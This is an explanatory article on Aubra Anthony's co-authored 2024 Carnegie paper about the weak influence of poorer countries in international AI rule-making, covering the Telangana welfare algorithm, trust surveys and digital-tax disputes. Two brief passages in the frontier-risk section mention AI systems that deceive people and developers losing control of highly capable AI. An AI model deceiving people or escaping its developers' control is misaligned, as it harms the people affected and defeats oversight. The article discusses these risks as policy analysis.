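# Aubra Anthony on Global South participation in international AI rule-making

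## Who Aubra Anthony is, and who was writing AI rules in 2024

Aubra Anthony trained as a physicist, then moved into technology policy and has since worked on how digital technology, particularly artificial intelligence (AI), affects people in poorer countries. The main source for Anthony's views on international AI rules is *Advancing a More Global Agenda for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Anthony, Sharma and Noor, 2024), which the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington, published on 30 April 2024. Anthony, Lakshmee Sharma and Elina Noor argue that these rules carry the assumptions of rich countries, and that bringing more countries into the talks is a first step that will not correct this by itself. They write as "we" throughout, so the paper's claims belong to all three.

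Few of these rules are laws, and compliance is often voluntary. By 2024 governments, companies and international organisations had adopted hundreds of guides, frameworks and sets of principles on AI, according to the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of the Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI (the UN Advisory Body). Governments' international initiatives multiplied from 2023 onwards, after the release of ChatGPT, so the field had changed a good deal in the eighteen months before Anthony and the co-authors were writing.

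### Career and publications

Anthony earned a doctorate in physics at the University of Texas at Austin, working on an international neutrino experiment, and then coordinated data analysis for a cosmology collaboration as a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Colorado. Anthony's first policy work was on surveillance and privacy in the United States. A science-policy fellowship led Anthony to the US Agency for International Development (USAID), then the US government's main foreign-aid agency. Anthony later headed a team of researchers there studying digital technology in development, according to the Carnegie Endowment's biographical page, *Aubra Anthony*. Anthony also led the group that drafted USAID's first *Digital Strategy*.

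*Reflecting the Past, Shaping the Future*, by Paul, Jolley and Anthony, is a guide to machine learning that USAID published in 2018. It deals only with individual projects, and is written for aid workers who fund or manage them but can't build the models themselves. In machine learning, a computer finds patterns in existing data and uses them to make predictions. Paul and colleagues explain that a model reproduces the patterns in its training data, including unfair ones, and may give wrong answers in a setting unlike the one its data came from. They argue that people who know a region or a sector can catch such errors by asking hard questions, and have a duty to do so.

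Anthony's work first addressed international rule-making in USAID's *Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2022), the agency's first plan of this kind. Anthony led the effort to turn the earlier research into the plan, and Anthony's team prepared it with contributions from across the agency, so its positions are USAID's and only indirect evidence of Anthony's own. USAID observed that several prominent AI initiatives sought consensus but drew their members substantially, or entirely, from developed countries with strong AI sectors, and it asked who was part of that consensus. It proposed supporting more representation for developing countries in international forums. The paper Anthony co-wrote two years later treated representation as insufficient.

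Anthony had joined Carnegie by August 2022 and explained the move from science to policy in the Carnegie Endowment's *New Scholar Spotlight* (2022). Anthony wrote that scientific training had presented technology as a neutral tool, but policy work showed that designers build their own assumptions into it. The example came from a speaker at a workshop at Ashesi University in Ghana, who described a machine-learning application that used data on driving in suburban America to judge whether drivers were insurable. It failed badly in West Africa. Anthony heard the story second-hand and gives no figures, so it illustrates the concern but proves little about how common such failures are.

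Anthony was a senior fellow and later a nonresident scholar at Carnegie, and has since left. Anthony is now a teaching assistant professor at the University of Tennessee's College of Emerging and Collaborative Studies, according to the World Bank's contributor page, *Aubra Anthony*.

The 2024 paper opened a Carnegie project, *AI and the Global Majority*. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Artificial Intelligence and the Global Majority*, the project aimed to amplify ideas from groups and places with little representation in global discussions of AI, through a series of papers on how people outside rich countries experience the technology and how governance could adapt. Anthony, Sharma and Noor wrote the framing piece, and the companion papers are narrower. Jake Okechukwu Effoduh wrote on whether Kenyan cattle herders could understand an AI tool's output, Jun-E Tan and Rachel Gong on platform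 workers in Southeast Asia, and Ranjit Singh on the everyday ethics of governing AI. Chijioke Okorie and Vukosi Marivate wrote on copyright and African-language research, and Carolina Botero on copyright in Latin America.

All seven of those writers spoke at an online panel that Anthony and Noor moderated on 9 May 2024. The Carnegie Endowment announced it in *AI Governance for the Global Majority* (2024). The speakers worked at institutions in Canada, Malaysia, the United States, South Africa and Colombia. Several of the cases in the framing piece come from their papers, so the panel presented the project's evidence rather than testing it independently.

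### Global South and Global Majority

Anthony and colleagues use "Global South" and "Global North" for states and institutions. The South is, broadly, poorer and formerly colonised countries, and the North is richer ones. They use "Global Majority" and "Global Minority" for people and communities. The Global Majority are those who have experienced exploitation, racialisation or marginalisation in relation to the Minority, and they make up most of the world's population. Anthony and colleagues take "Global Majority" from Rosemary Campbell-Stephens, who uses it for people who are Black, Asian, Brown, of dual heritage or indigenous to the global South, and for those whom others have labelled ethnic minorities.

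The second pair is included because a boundary based on geography alone would be in the wrong place. Anthony and colleagues trace many AI harms to inequality and imbalances of power, which also exist within rich countries. Their American example is a set of commercial algorithms for healthcare decisions, whose racial bias cut the number of Black patients identified for extra care by more than half. Those patients live in the Global North but belong to the Global Majority. On this account, they and a farmer in Kenya both lack the power to raise the alarm and obtain redress when a system fails them.

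The terms are not always used consistently. Anthony and colleagues at one point write of governments "in the Global Majority", though their own definition would put those governments in the Global South. Okolo (2026), in a co-written chapter, uses "Global Majority" differently, applying it to countries in Africa, Asia, the Caribbean, Latin America and Oceania. Anthony and colleagues count China in the Global South, although it is one of the two leading AI powers, so any statistic about Southern exclusion depends on whether China is included.

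### The forums and their members

Four kinds of body did much of the international work on AI before the UN took a larger part.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is a group of 38 mostly rich countries that compares and coordinates economic policy. Its 2019 AI Principles are a non-binding statement of what trustworthy AI requires, and non-member governments may also adhere to them.

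The Group of Seven (G7) consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union also takes part. In 2023, under its Hiroshima AI Process, the G7 agreed on guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI.

The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) brings governments and experts together for applied projects and shared analysis. Canada and France launched it in June 2020 with twelve other countries and the European Union. India and Mexico were among the founders, but most of the others were rich countries. Anthony and colleagues say that GPAI long struggled to recruit beyond the Global North but has recently made progress. GPAI was never fully separate from the OECD, which served as its secretariat (Global Partners Digital, 2023).

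Standards bodies write technical specifications that companies then adopt, for instance on how to test a system or manage its risks. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have national standards bodies as members. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is a professional association, and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a UN agency. Influential national and regional bodies include the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the United States and the European committees CEN and CENELEC.

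Formal membership is a weaker guide to influence in standards bodies than in the other forums, because a country also needs specialists who can follow long technical negotiations. Anthony and colleagues note that familiarity with the process varies widely between countries and industries. The United Nations counted three AI standards from ISO, IEC, IEEE and ITU in 2018 and 117 by June 2024. These bodies had no agreed definitions of fairness, safety or transparency, so their committees also decide what those words will mean in practice. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* argues that broader access for low- and middle-income countries would make the results more legitimate and better suited to differing needs.

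### Two counts of the imbalance

The 2024 paper opens with a 2020 count of 214 initiatives on AI ethics, governance and social good, 58 percent of which came from Europe and North America. The count comes from The Future Society's *Areas for Future Action in Responsible AI*, a study prepared for GPAI's first plenary in December 2020. An "initiative" could be a law, a set of guidelines, a research agenda, an alliance or a regular conference. The total includes 52 social good entries, which are applied projects rather than rules.

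Africa supplied three of the initiatives, or 1.4 percent. Emerging and developing economies other than China supplied 19, about 9 percent, and 14 of those were social-good projects. The gap was widest among the 179 initiatives that dealt with ethics or governance, only five of which came from these economies. The remaining 42 percent of the catalogue therefore cannot simply be counted as the Global South's share.

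Part of the gap probably comes from how the catalogue was compiled. The Future Society said that it was not comprehensive and that its compilers' backgrounds and languages had likely affected which regions were missing. Working to a tight deadline, the researchers started from existing inventories and then searched in badly underrepresented countries, but significant gaps remained for African, Arabic, South-East Asian and Central and Eastern European initiatives. The true Northern share was probably somewhat lower than 58 percent. The count was also more than three years old when Anthony and the co-authors used it. The Igarapé Institute's *Governance Gaps* (2025) describes a newer database with 734 AI-related initiatives from 78 countries and regional organisations as of 2024, compared with 38 countries and regions in the older catalogue. The two projects used different inclusion criteria,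 so the increase cannot show how far the imbalance has narrowed.

The second count appeared in September 2024, after the Carnegie paper, and it measures participation by states. The UN Advisory Body took seven initiatives from outside the UN and checked which countries had endorsed each one:

- the OECD AI Principles (2019)
- the AI principles of the Group of 20 large economies, the G20 (2019)
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's convention on AI (2022–2024)
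- a GPAI ministerial declaration (2022)
- a G7 ministers' statement (2023)
- the declarations from the first two AI summits, at Bletchley Park (2023) and Seoul (2024)

Seven countries were party to all of them and 118 to none. The table breaks down the United Nations figures by the regional groups the UN uses for its 193 member states.

| UN regional group | Member states | Party to none of the seven |
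|---|---|---|
| Western European and Others | 29 | 0 |
| Eastern European | 23 | 1 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 |
| African | 54 | 48 |

Both headline numbers depend on which initiatives were sampled. The seven countries party to all seven initiatives are the members of the G7, and no other country could have joined them because one of the initiatives was a G7 statement. The initiatives also overlap: the G20 drew its principles from the OECD's, and GPAI shared the OECD's staff. More importantly, the UN Advisory Body left out the UN's own instruments, including a General Assembly resolution on AI that all member states had adopted in March 2024. Including that resolution would reduce the number of countries party to none of the initiatives from 118 to zero. The count also excluded purely regional initiatives and gave countries no credit for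 belonging to the European Union or the African Union. The figure of 118 therefore describes exclusion from the selective forums, not from AI governance altogether. The regional pattern of that exclusion is stark enough that disputes over any one entry would not change it.

Endorsement is also a weak measure of influence, because a government can sign a text that others drafted. However, the OECD principles, the Hiroshima process and the Council of Europe convention are all open to supporters beyond the countries that started them. The UN Advisory Body acknowledged this, but doubted that such openness would deliver representation or legitimacy fast enough to keep up with the spread of AI. The major initiatives also gave relatively little attention to access to computing power, the governance of training data and the use of AI in armed conflict, three issues that mattered greatly to some regions.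 The Advisory Body attributed this imbalance to underrepresentation.

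## Why more seats would not be enough

The UN Advisory Body's explanation implies that broader membership would produce better rules. Anthony and colleagues agree only in part, arguing that rules will still fail if the people who write them misjudge AI's benefits and risks for the Global Majority. A new member can join a forum and find that the draft under negotiation assumes plentiful local data and easy access to a developer.

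Anthony and colleagues give three overlapping causes for the misjudgement. Companies in the Global North make most AI systems, and much of the rest of the world only uses them. Rule-makers treat AI as a technical product and neglect the society around it. Popular principles such as explainability and openness presuppose access that many people lack. They fear that people will lose trust in AI as a result, which would also deprive poorer countries of its benefits.

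### Consumers and producers

Building an AI system involves decisions that look technical but depend on values. Anthony and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts whether a patient has tuberculosis. Its developers must decide whether to accept more false alarms or more missed cases, and a country that imports the model also gets their decision, although a different balance may suit its health system better.

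A government that imports AI could regulate it, but may worry that strict rules will drive away investment it badly needs. A research centre run by Google or Microsoft looks like a route to growth, even if the deal sends data and talent abroad. Such a government has reason to endorse international principles but enforce them lightly. The pressure is greater on small economies, which have much less to bargain with than a large market like India. Foreign platforms accept India's liability laws because they want Indian users.

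According to Anthony and colleagues, multinational companies usually keep their policy and responsible-AI teams at headquarters, often in the United States, while regional offices handle sales and local operations. A person who complains to a regional office about a harmful decision therefore reaches someone with no power over the model. A rule guaranteeing the right to complain would achieve little here, even if the company followed it fully.

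The paper offers no evidence for this account of regional offices and names no company. Effoduh (2024), in *A Global South Perspective on Explainable AI*, gives it some indirect support. Currency dealers in Nigeria's capital used a foreign-made app to forecast exchange rates and thought they were unlikely to learn even the names of its developers. Effoduh's interviews show that the dealers could not reach the developers, but not that a regional office turned anyone away.

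Openness is a common answer to this concentration of power, because public code and models let smaller groups build their own versions. Anthony and colleagues accept that it has helped, notably with models for Indian and Southeast Asian languages, but they doubt that it changes who is in charge. SeaLLM, a model for Southeast Asian languages, builds on Meta's Llama 2, which many people do not consider open source because its licence is restrictive. Systems built with Google's free TensorFlow software suit Google's chips and cloud service. A rule that promotes openness without addressing computing power may therefore strengthen the companies it was meant to restrain.

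### Exported norms and the Telangana case

Anthony and colleagues call AI "sociotechnical", meaning that it both shapes and is shaped by the society that builds or uses it. From this they derive the term "sociotechnical supremacy". A country with the most advanced technology has technological supremacy. It gains sociotechnical supremacy when its developers' values, biases and worldviews are embedded in the models and datasets it exports and become the starting point for what others build.

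Their example is ride-hailing. Uber designed its algorithm to assign individual jobs to people in rich countries who wanted extra income during a recession. The company then took the model to countries where taxi driving was an established informal trade with strong networks and unions. Some drivers reportedly gained steadier incomes, but the system also weakened their ability to organise and bargain together. A regulator who tested only how well the algorithm matched drivers with passengers would miss that effect.

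Data can mislead in the same way. In some communities people consider it bad luck to count their children, so answers to a survey question about how many children they have will be systematically wrong. A technical check for missing entries would not reveal the problem.

The largest case in the paper comes from India. According to Anthony and colleagues, an algorithm for detecting welfare fraud removed 1.9 million claimants, and a recheck of a sample of 200,000 people found that about 15,000 of the removals, or 7 percent, were wrong. They cite a summary on Interesting Engineering for these figures. The original investigation, by Tapasya, Sambhav and Joshi (2024), ran on Al Jazeera, and the Pulitzer Center also published the full text as *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India's Telangana* (2024).

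The investigation concerned subsidised food in the state of Telangana. Between 2014 and 2019 the state cancelled more than 1.86 million food cards, which it issues to families rather than individuals. The state did not use the algorithm, Samagra Vedika, in the food scheme until 2016, so it cannot have caused every cancellation.

Samagra Vedika searches up to 30 government databases. These record names and addresses inconsistently, so the software estimates which entries refer to the same person. If it finds a close enough match with, say, a car owner, it marks the family as ineligible. It wrongly matched Syed Ali, a rickshaw puller, with a car owner named Syed Hyder Ali. Officials could overrule the software if they gave reasons and evidence, but they often accepted its result. When Ali's widow, Bismillah Bee, traced the car's real owner, officials admitted the mistake. They then refused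 her the card because, they said, the family earned too much, which was also untrue.

The 7 percent figure comes from families' applications, not from a sample of the cancelled cards. In April 2022 India's Supreme Court ordered Telangana to verify the cancelled cards in the field, and the state received 491,899 applications. By July it had processed 205,734 of them and approved 15,471, or 7.5 percent. Families with a good case had more reason to apply, which would raise the rate. But other eligible families may not have heard of the process, and the state was reviewing its own decisions, so the error rate across all the cancelled cards could be higher or lower. Telangana's government had put wrong matches of vehicles and houses at under 5 percent and said it had corrected most of them. Amnesty International (2024) raised concerns about the rights to social security and privacy, but it was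 responding to the same reporting, so it isn't independent confirmation.

The case supports the sociotechnical argument better than it supports the claim about exports. According to the Pulitzer Center text, a company called Posidex Technologies built Samagra Vedika for the Hyderabad police to profile people of interest, and the state then moved it into welfare. There, a family can lose its food because of a false match, and the family has to prove the match wrong. Nothing in the report suggests that the software was foreign.

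The case also suggests that more seats would not be enough, although Anthony and colleagues do not use it to argue this. India was already a member of GPAI when officials rejected Bee's application in 2021. More Indian delegates abroad would hardly have helped, because the problem was how a state government used the software.

### Explainability and openness in practice

Explainability means people can find out why a system produced a particular result. Anthony and colleagues object that rule-makers usually judge it from the position of the person closest to the model. They illustrate this with a case about cattle in Kenya from Effoduh's fieldwork.

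Dairy farmers in Kiambu County uploaded photographs of their cows to a mobile platform, which returned a diagnosis and suggested treatment. The software often labelled Boran and Sahiwal cattle as undernourished, but these breeds are naturally lean because they walk long distances to graze and need less feed. The ideal weight it displayed resembled that of much larger Holstein, Angus or Hereford cattle. Anthony and colleagues state as fact that the developers had trained the tool on Western breeds and that the herders were unaware of the mismatch. Effoduh more cautiously writes that unrepresentative data "may be partly responsible". The herders did suspect that the tool didn't suit their animals, but had no way to check.

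Effoduh's version is the stronger argument about explainability. If the developers could see that the model was comparing every cow with a Holstein, a technical standard might count the system as explainable, even though the herders still would not know whether a cow needed extra feed.

The OECD's version of the principle takes such users into account by calling for information that suits the context, so that people can challenge a result. But Effoduh notes that there is no consensus on what makes a system explainable, or on who should set the test and for whom. Explanations can also sometimes be improved without a better model. In Tanzania, Effoduh met midwives and health workers whose organisation used AI to interpret ultrasound scans. After the developers trained them, they explained the results to patients in Swahili and said where the software might be wrong.

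A principle that encourages open data does little for a researcher whose national law forbids using the data. Masakhane, a network of researchers who work on African languages, wanted to train models on Biblical texts in more than 300 languages, a rare resource for languages with little written material online. Anyone could read the texts, but the US-based Jehovah's Witnesses held the copyright, and the researchers met restrictions when they asked for formal access. Anthony and colleagues' only source for this account is a 2023 post on the website Walled Culture. Some countries have copyright exceptions that allow researchers to analyse protected texts by computer, but no Latin American country had one for research when the paper appeared.

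Other communities complain that technology companies and researchers expect them to donate recordings and traditional knowledge for the public good, often without payment or control over later use. Anthony and colleagues quote Chijioke Okorie and Vukosi Marivate on this: "People always recommend the sharing of property when such property is not theirs." These communities want owners to have more control, whereas Masakhane needed an owner to have less. Both are Global Majority interests, so hearing from more people would not settle which one a rule should favour.

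All these cases concern particular systems or national laws. Anthony and colleagues do not trace any of them to a clause in an international agreement, or compare rules written with and without Southern participation. The paper therefore doesn't demonstrate its central claim, but the claim is a reasonable inference, because a delegate cannot correct an assumption that nobody in the room has noticed.

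### Who distrusts AI

The paper's evidence for a loss of trust is weaker. Anthony and colleagues write that distrust of AI was highest in lower-income countries, and cite *The world is split on its trust in artificial intelligence*, a press page from the British safety charity Lloyd's Register Foundation. The foundation says there that "clear majorities" in several low-income regions expected AI to do mostly harm, but its full report, *World Risk Poll 2021* (2022), contradicts this. Eastern Africa was the only region where more than half of people (51 percent) expected mostly harm. In Southern Asia and the other African regions, the share was between 33 and 37 percent.

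The difference between rich and poor countries was also modest. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *People and countries with lower incomes most wary of potential harms* puts the share expecting mostly harm at 35 percent in low-income countries and 34 percent in lower-middle-income ones, compared with 28 percent worldwide and 34 percent in the United States.

The poll's interviewers described AI as machines or robots that can think and make decisions on their own, and asked whether it would mostly help or mostly harm people in the respondent's country over the next 20 years. They did not ask about trust. The poll took place in 2021, before ChatGPT. Among people without internet access, 28 percent expected AI to mostly help, compared with 44 percent of those with access, so unfamiliarity may explain part of the pessimism.

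More recent surveys mostly suggest the opposite. For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed 48,340 people online in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. Their summary, *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (2025), reports that 57 percent of people in emerging economies trusted AI systems, compared with 39 percent in advanced economies. The difference remained after they controlled for age and education.

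However, online surveys miss people who are offline. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the Nigerian respondents were more urban and better educated than the general population. The 47 countries also do not include Kenya, Tanzania or Uganda, where the 2021 poll found particularly widespread fear of harm.

*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) largely avoids the first problem because its interviewers met people face to face in most of the poorer countries. Half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 31 percent of people in Kenya, 30 percent in South Africa, 24 percent in Nigeria and 19 percent in India. Brazil, however, was close to the United States at 48 percent. Among Indians, 89 percent trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 44 percent of Americans. These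 views may not be settled, since only 14 percent of Indians and 12 percent of Kenyans had heard a lot about AI.

One survey of young people covered some of the missing countries. Restless Development, a charity, ran it with academics at Makerere and Cambridge universities in ten countries, including Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda. Nearly 80 percent of respondents expected AI to improve their education, according to Stuff.

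Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), which covers 32 countries, describes excitement and nervousness about AI as nearly equal worldwide and often present in the same person. The survey found that 77 percent of respondents in Thailand were excited and 61 percent nervous, compared with 36 percent and 67 percent in Australia. Stanford HAI notes that nervousness rose more sharply in India than in any other country between 2024 and 2025.

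The general claim that poorer countries distrust AI most does not fit the recent evidence, although it may still hold in some places that pollsters seldom reach. This weakens the wider argument only to a limited extent, because people can trust a system that doesn't deserve it. In Telangana, officials' confidence in the software made its errors so hard to correct. Anthony and colleagues call this tendency "AI authority", but it is hard to reconcile with their warning that trust is falling short. Their cases give better grounds for asking whether systems are trustworthy than for predicting that people will reject them.

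### Frontier risks and everyday harms

Anthony and colleagues write that the main AI risks facing the Global South today often have less to do with Northern ideas of AI safety, which concern systemic failures, than with long-standing patterns of extraction, exclusion and marginalisation. The Telangana families are an example of exclusion. As an example of extraction, the paper cites contract workers in Kenya, India and the Philippines who review hundreds of items a day for technology companies. Some of the material shows murder or child abuse, and the workers often have little or no access to counselling. Anthony and colleagues also expect AI's long-term risks to reach people everywhere.

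In *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) think that general concern about AI is not enough and that these countries need to consider highly capable AI in particular. By this they mean future systems that match or exceed people at economically valuable tasks and can pursue long-term goals with little supervision. They thought such systems were likely within five to ten years. In their view, these systems could make poorer countries poorer, their wars deadlier and their authoritarian governments more durable. They also foresee mass manipulation and deeper cultural subordination, and they think developers might lose control of the systems, with consequences up to human extinction.

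Their economic reason for expecting the South to suffer more is that many Southern countries compete by offering cheap labour. AI first automates office work that Northern companies had moved abroad, such as telemarketing and IT services, so those companies bring the work home. Robots with advanced AI could then do the same to manufacturing. Countries that had relied on low wages would lose export income, while most of the gains would go to the countries that own the technology.

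The economic and cultural dangers overlap with Anthony and colleagues' concerns, such as dependence on foreign technology and an unequal share of the gains. Their paper does not discuss armed conflict or authoritarian rule, whereas Abungu and colleagues count recurring conflict, weak state institutions and high trust in technology among the South's vulnerabilities. The two groups disagree mainly over timing and attention. If Abungu and colleagues are right, a Southern government that leaves frontier AI to richer countries will have no influence over the systems that could affect it most.

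Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025), in *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*, argue that a poor country does not have to choose between safety and development. M-PESA, Kenya's mobile-money service, spread because its security and institutional backing reassured users. In Costa Rica, a ransomware attack in 2022 hit more than 20 government agencies and cost about 2.4 percent of annual GDP. Neither case involved AI, so both are analogies. Wiaterek and colleagues also say that cybercrime cost African countries 10 percent of their GDP, or $4.12 billion. These numbers cannot both be right, because Africa's combined GDP is trillions of dollars, but their main point does not depend on either figure. They use "safety" to cover everything from catastrophic misuse to bias, and they agree with the 2024 paper that generic global frameworks miss local risks.

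In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, Orembo (2026) argues that the safety agenda had not closed that gap by July 2026, when the UN's Global Dialogue first met. Orembo, who works at the think tank Research ICT Africa, distinguishes model risks from deployment risks. Model risks come from what a system can do, such as deceive people or help someone make a biological weapon. Deployment risks arise when institutions put a system to use, as when a credit-scoring tool shuts out informal workers or a welfare system allows no appeal. A model can pass every frontier safety test and still cause harm in a country whose languages and institutions the testers never considered. Orembo's starkest example, from the UN Scientific Panel's preliminary report, is of machine translations that translated antibiotics as insecticides.

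Orembo calls the concerns about frontier AI legitimate, but objects that safety institutes, which evaluate advanced models, concentrate on those concerns and that few Southern countries belong to the institutes' international network. Countries that cannot test imported systems depend on evidence from elsewhere, so harms from deployed systems go largely unmeasured and have little effect on the rules.

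Kenya already takes part in the network, but Orembo says it still needs the technical capacity to evaluate imported frontier systems and run independent tests. Without that capacity, a member has little evidence of its own to contribute. This gives Anthony and colleagues' central claim a mechanism that their paper lacks. Orembo gives examples of deployment harms but no figures for how common they are, which is consistent with the complaint that nobody is measuring them.

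## What Anthony and co-authors propose

Anthony and colleagues group their recommendations under the three causes of misjudgement. They agree that poorer countries need better digital infrastructure, more representative data and more trained people, but because these will take a long time, they concentrate on what governments and companies could do sooner. The table lists their main proposals for wider participation.

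| Proposal | Who would act | Through which body | Cause addressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint bargaining | Southern governments | African Union, Organization of American States, G20, UN | Northern companies make most AI |
| Larger role in technical standards, with training | Southern governments, Northern standards agencies | ISO, IEEE, NIST, CEN, CENELEC | Northern companies make most AI |
| Shared reporting of AI harms | US agencies, Southern regulators | Federal Trade Commission, US AI Safety Institute | Northern companies make most AI |
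| Funding for Southern policy research | Northern governments, other donors | Development agencies | Rule-makers neglect the society around AI |
| "Track 1.5" exchanges | Officials and outside experts from several Southern regions | None named | Rule-makers neglect the society around AI |
| Listening sessions | Northern governments | African Union, Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), Organization of American States | Principles presuppose access that people lack |

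### How the proposals would work

Joint bargaining would give small economies some of the leverage that India gets from its large market. Anthony and colleagues wanted the African Union to explain in its AI strategy how members could gain leverage together, and to connect AI with the continent's free-trade area. They also saw an opportunity in the G20, because Brazil held the presidency in 2024 and South Africa would follow. That opportunity has passed for now, since the United States boycotted the Johannesburg summit in November 2025 and took over the presidency the next month.

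Anthony and co-authors propose that Southern countries choose the negotiations in standards bodies that matter most to them and enter early, ideally with a Northern partner. NIST already exchanged information on cybersecurity standards with trading partners such as India. Newcomers would need training in the process, but the paper does not say who would pay for that training or for sending specialists to meetings year after year.

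US agencies would work with consumer-protection and competition authorities in the Global South on a harm-reporting system that records incidents and sorts complaints. Companies would connect their regional offices to the responsible-AI teams at headquarters. This could help people whose complaints now go to a sales office. It would have done little for the Telangana families, because no American company appears in that case.

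Anthony and colleagues ask donors to fund policy research in the South because rules that suit rich countries often will not suit others. They also want money for journalists, unions and community groups, who may see harm before regulators do. They propose Track 1.5 exchanges, which are semi-official meetings where officials and outside experts can explore positions without committing their governments. These are meant to help Southern regions compare experience and enter formal negotiations better prepared.

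Listening sessions are the weakest of these tools, because a government can listen and change nothing. They could still reveal conflicts between good aims, such as when a push for open data undermines a community's control over its own knowledge.

Several other recommendations concern rules and contracts. The United States could use export controls or trade arrangements to make companies respect importing countries' safety standards. The OECD could revise its guidance on responsible business to cover more of the risks that companies create abroad. Southern governments could negotiate terms for foreign research centres so that the centres work on local problems.

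Some steps don't need consent from the Global North. Governments could adopt copyright exceptions for research, and communities could learn from each other's data licences. Te Hiku Media, a Māori organisation in New Zealand, has already written a protective licence.

### A worked example: taxing technology companies

Tax is the clearest example of why Anthony and colleagues want countries to act together. Many governments would like a larger share of what foreign technology companies earn from their residents. One way to get it is a digital services tax, which EconoFact's *The US–EU Dispute Over Digital Services Taxes* describes as a tax on the gross revenues of companies with no physical presence in the taxing country. The companies large enough to pay are mostly American, and both the Biden and Trump administrations objected strongly to the tax. Anthony and colleagues warned that higher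 taxes on these companies would put individual countries "in the crosshairs of U.S. discontent".

Suppose foreign platforms earn $500 million a year in a country that sells $1 billion of goods a year to the United States. A 2 percent tax on that revenue raises $10 million. If Washington responds with an extra 10 percent tariff, the duty on those goods is $100 million at current sales. The exporters and their American customers share that cost, but the exporters could easily lose more than the country's treasury gains.

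If twenty such countries adopted the same tax, each would still stand to lose more than it gained, but retaliation would be more expensive for Washington, which would have to tax $20 billion of imports. American buyers could not escape the tariff by switching to another member of the group, and a company that wanted to avoid the tax would have to give up twenty markets. But Washington could offer one member an exemption, and that member would then do better by leaving. The group therefore needs a commitment that its members cannot easily abandon.

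Washington's main legal tool is Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs against foreign practices the US government judges unfair. According to the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Section 301 Investigation Digital Services Taxes*, Austria, France, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom agreed to withdraw their digital taxes in return for an end to suspended US tariffs. Turkey and India reached the same deal in November 2021. An OECD agreement on dividing multinationals' taxable profits was supposed to replace the national taxes. The OECD was still working on that agreement in 2025, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Trump Vows Export Curbs, Tariffs in Digital Tax Reprisal* (2025), and the United Kingdom had kept its 2 percent digital tax.

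US pressure grew in 2025. In a February memorandum, the White House told the US Trade Representative to consider reopening the Section 301 cases, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration warns France and other nations about tax on Big Tech*. In the summer, Trump threatened tariffs on every country with "Digital Taxes, Legislation, Rules, or Regulations" that he considered discriminatory. That wording covers far more than tax and could also reach India's liability laws for platforms. India abolished its remaining levy on online advertising in April 2025, and Canada dropped its digital tax in June, two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it.

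Governments can also use such taxes as a concession in trade negotiations. Tax experts told Moroses (2026), in *Digital Services Taxes May Give Leverage In US Trade Deals*, that they expected countries to offer to remove theirs in return for a broader trade agreement. A government might gain from this even if the tax never raises much revenue. This is a danger for a bloc, because each member can offer to remove its own tax in a separate deal.

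On 26 June 2026 Trump threatened a 100 percent tariff on all goods from any country that imposed a digital services tax on American companies, and said it would override existing trade deals. More than a dozen countries had such taxes, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua's *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax* (2026). The threat was aimed mainly at Europe. The European Union negotiates trade as a bloc and has a far larger market than most Southern alliances could offer, so negotiating as a large group does not by itself prevent threats.

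Whether Trump could carry out the threat is less clear. In February 2026 the Supreme Court had struck down tariffs that he imposed under emergency powers. Herzfeld (2026), in *Mocking Up the Digital Services Tax War Games*, takes the ruling as a sign that the court will read presidential tariff powers narrowly. But according to Third World Network, a White House official named Section 301 as the basis for the new tariff, and that law is still in use. In November 2026 the US Trade Representative proposed Section 301 tariffs on 14 economies, including India, Indonesia, Vietnam and Bangladesh, according to EconoTimes' *USTR Proposes Tariffs on 14 Economies as Markets Slide* (2026). That case concerns excess manufacturing capacity rather than digital taxes, but it shows that Southern exporters have reason to take Section 301 seriously.

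### The UN tax talks

Anthony and colleagues suggested that alliances press for better terms through bodies such as the OECD. African governments have instead led a campaign to move tax rule-making to the UN, where every member state has a vote. Negotiators there are drafting a framework convention and two protocols, additional treaties attached to it. One protocol, on services sold across borders, would expand the taxing rights of the country where the income arises, according to PwC's *UN tax negotiations move from concepts to treaty text* (2026).

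In New York in August 2026, delegates negotiated from complete drafts for the first time. *Midpoint of the UN Tax Convention Negotiations* (2026), by the sustainable development think tank IISD, reports that delegates seemed to agree that the services protocol should cover digital services taxes. They agreed much less on how to calculate the tax. Many OECD countries reject taxes on gross revenue, which a company owes even if it makes a loss. A tax on profit avoids that problem but requires a way to decide how much of a multinational's profit each country can tax. Kenya considered the draft's method for doing so legally unsound and open to abuse.

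The voting rule favours large coalitions because negotiators will decide on the protocols by majority if they cannot reach consensus. Some European delegates responded by asking for the right to choose which provisions would apply to their existing tax treaties. If they get it, countries in the South could win the vote without the new rules applying to their existing treaties with wealthy European countries.

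In *African negotiators claim ground in global tax battle* (2026), Africa Confidential judged the New York session an important procedural gain for African negotiators and their allies, but not a breakthrough on substance. A revised draft of the convention followed on 16 November. According to the Center for Economic and Social Rights' *The UN Tax Convention heads to Nairobi*, the draft met some states' demands but left several of the most important questions open. The next session began in Nairobi on 30 November, and the final texts are due before the General Assembly in 2027.

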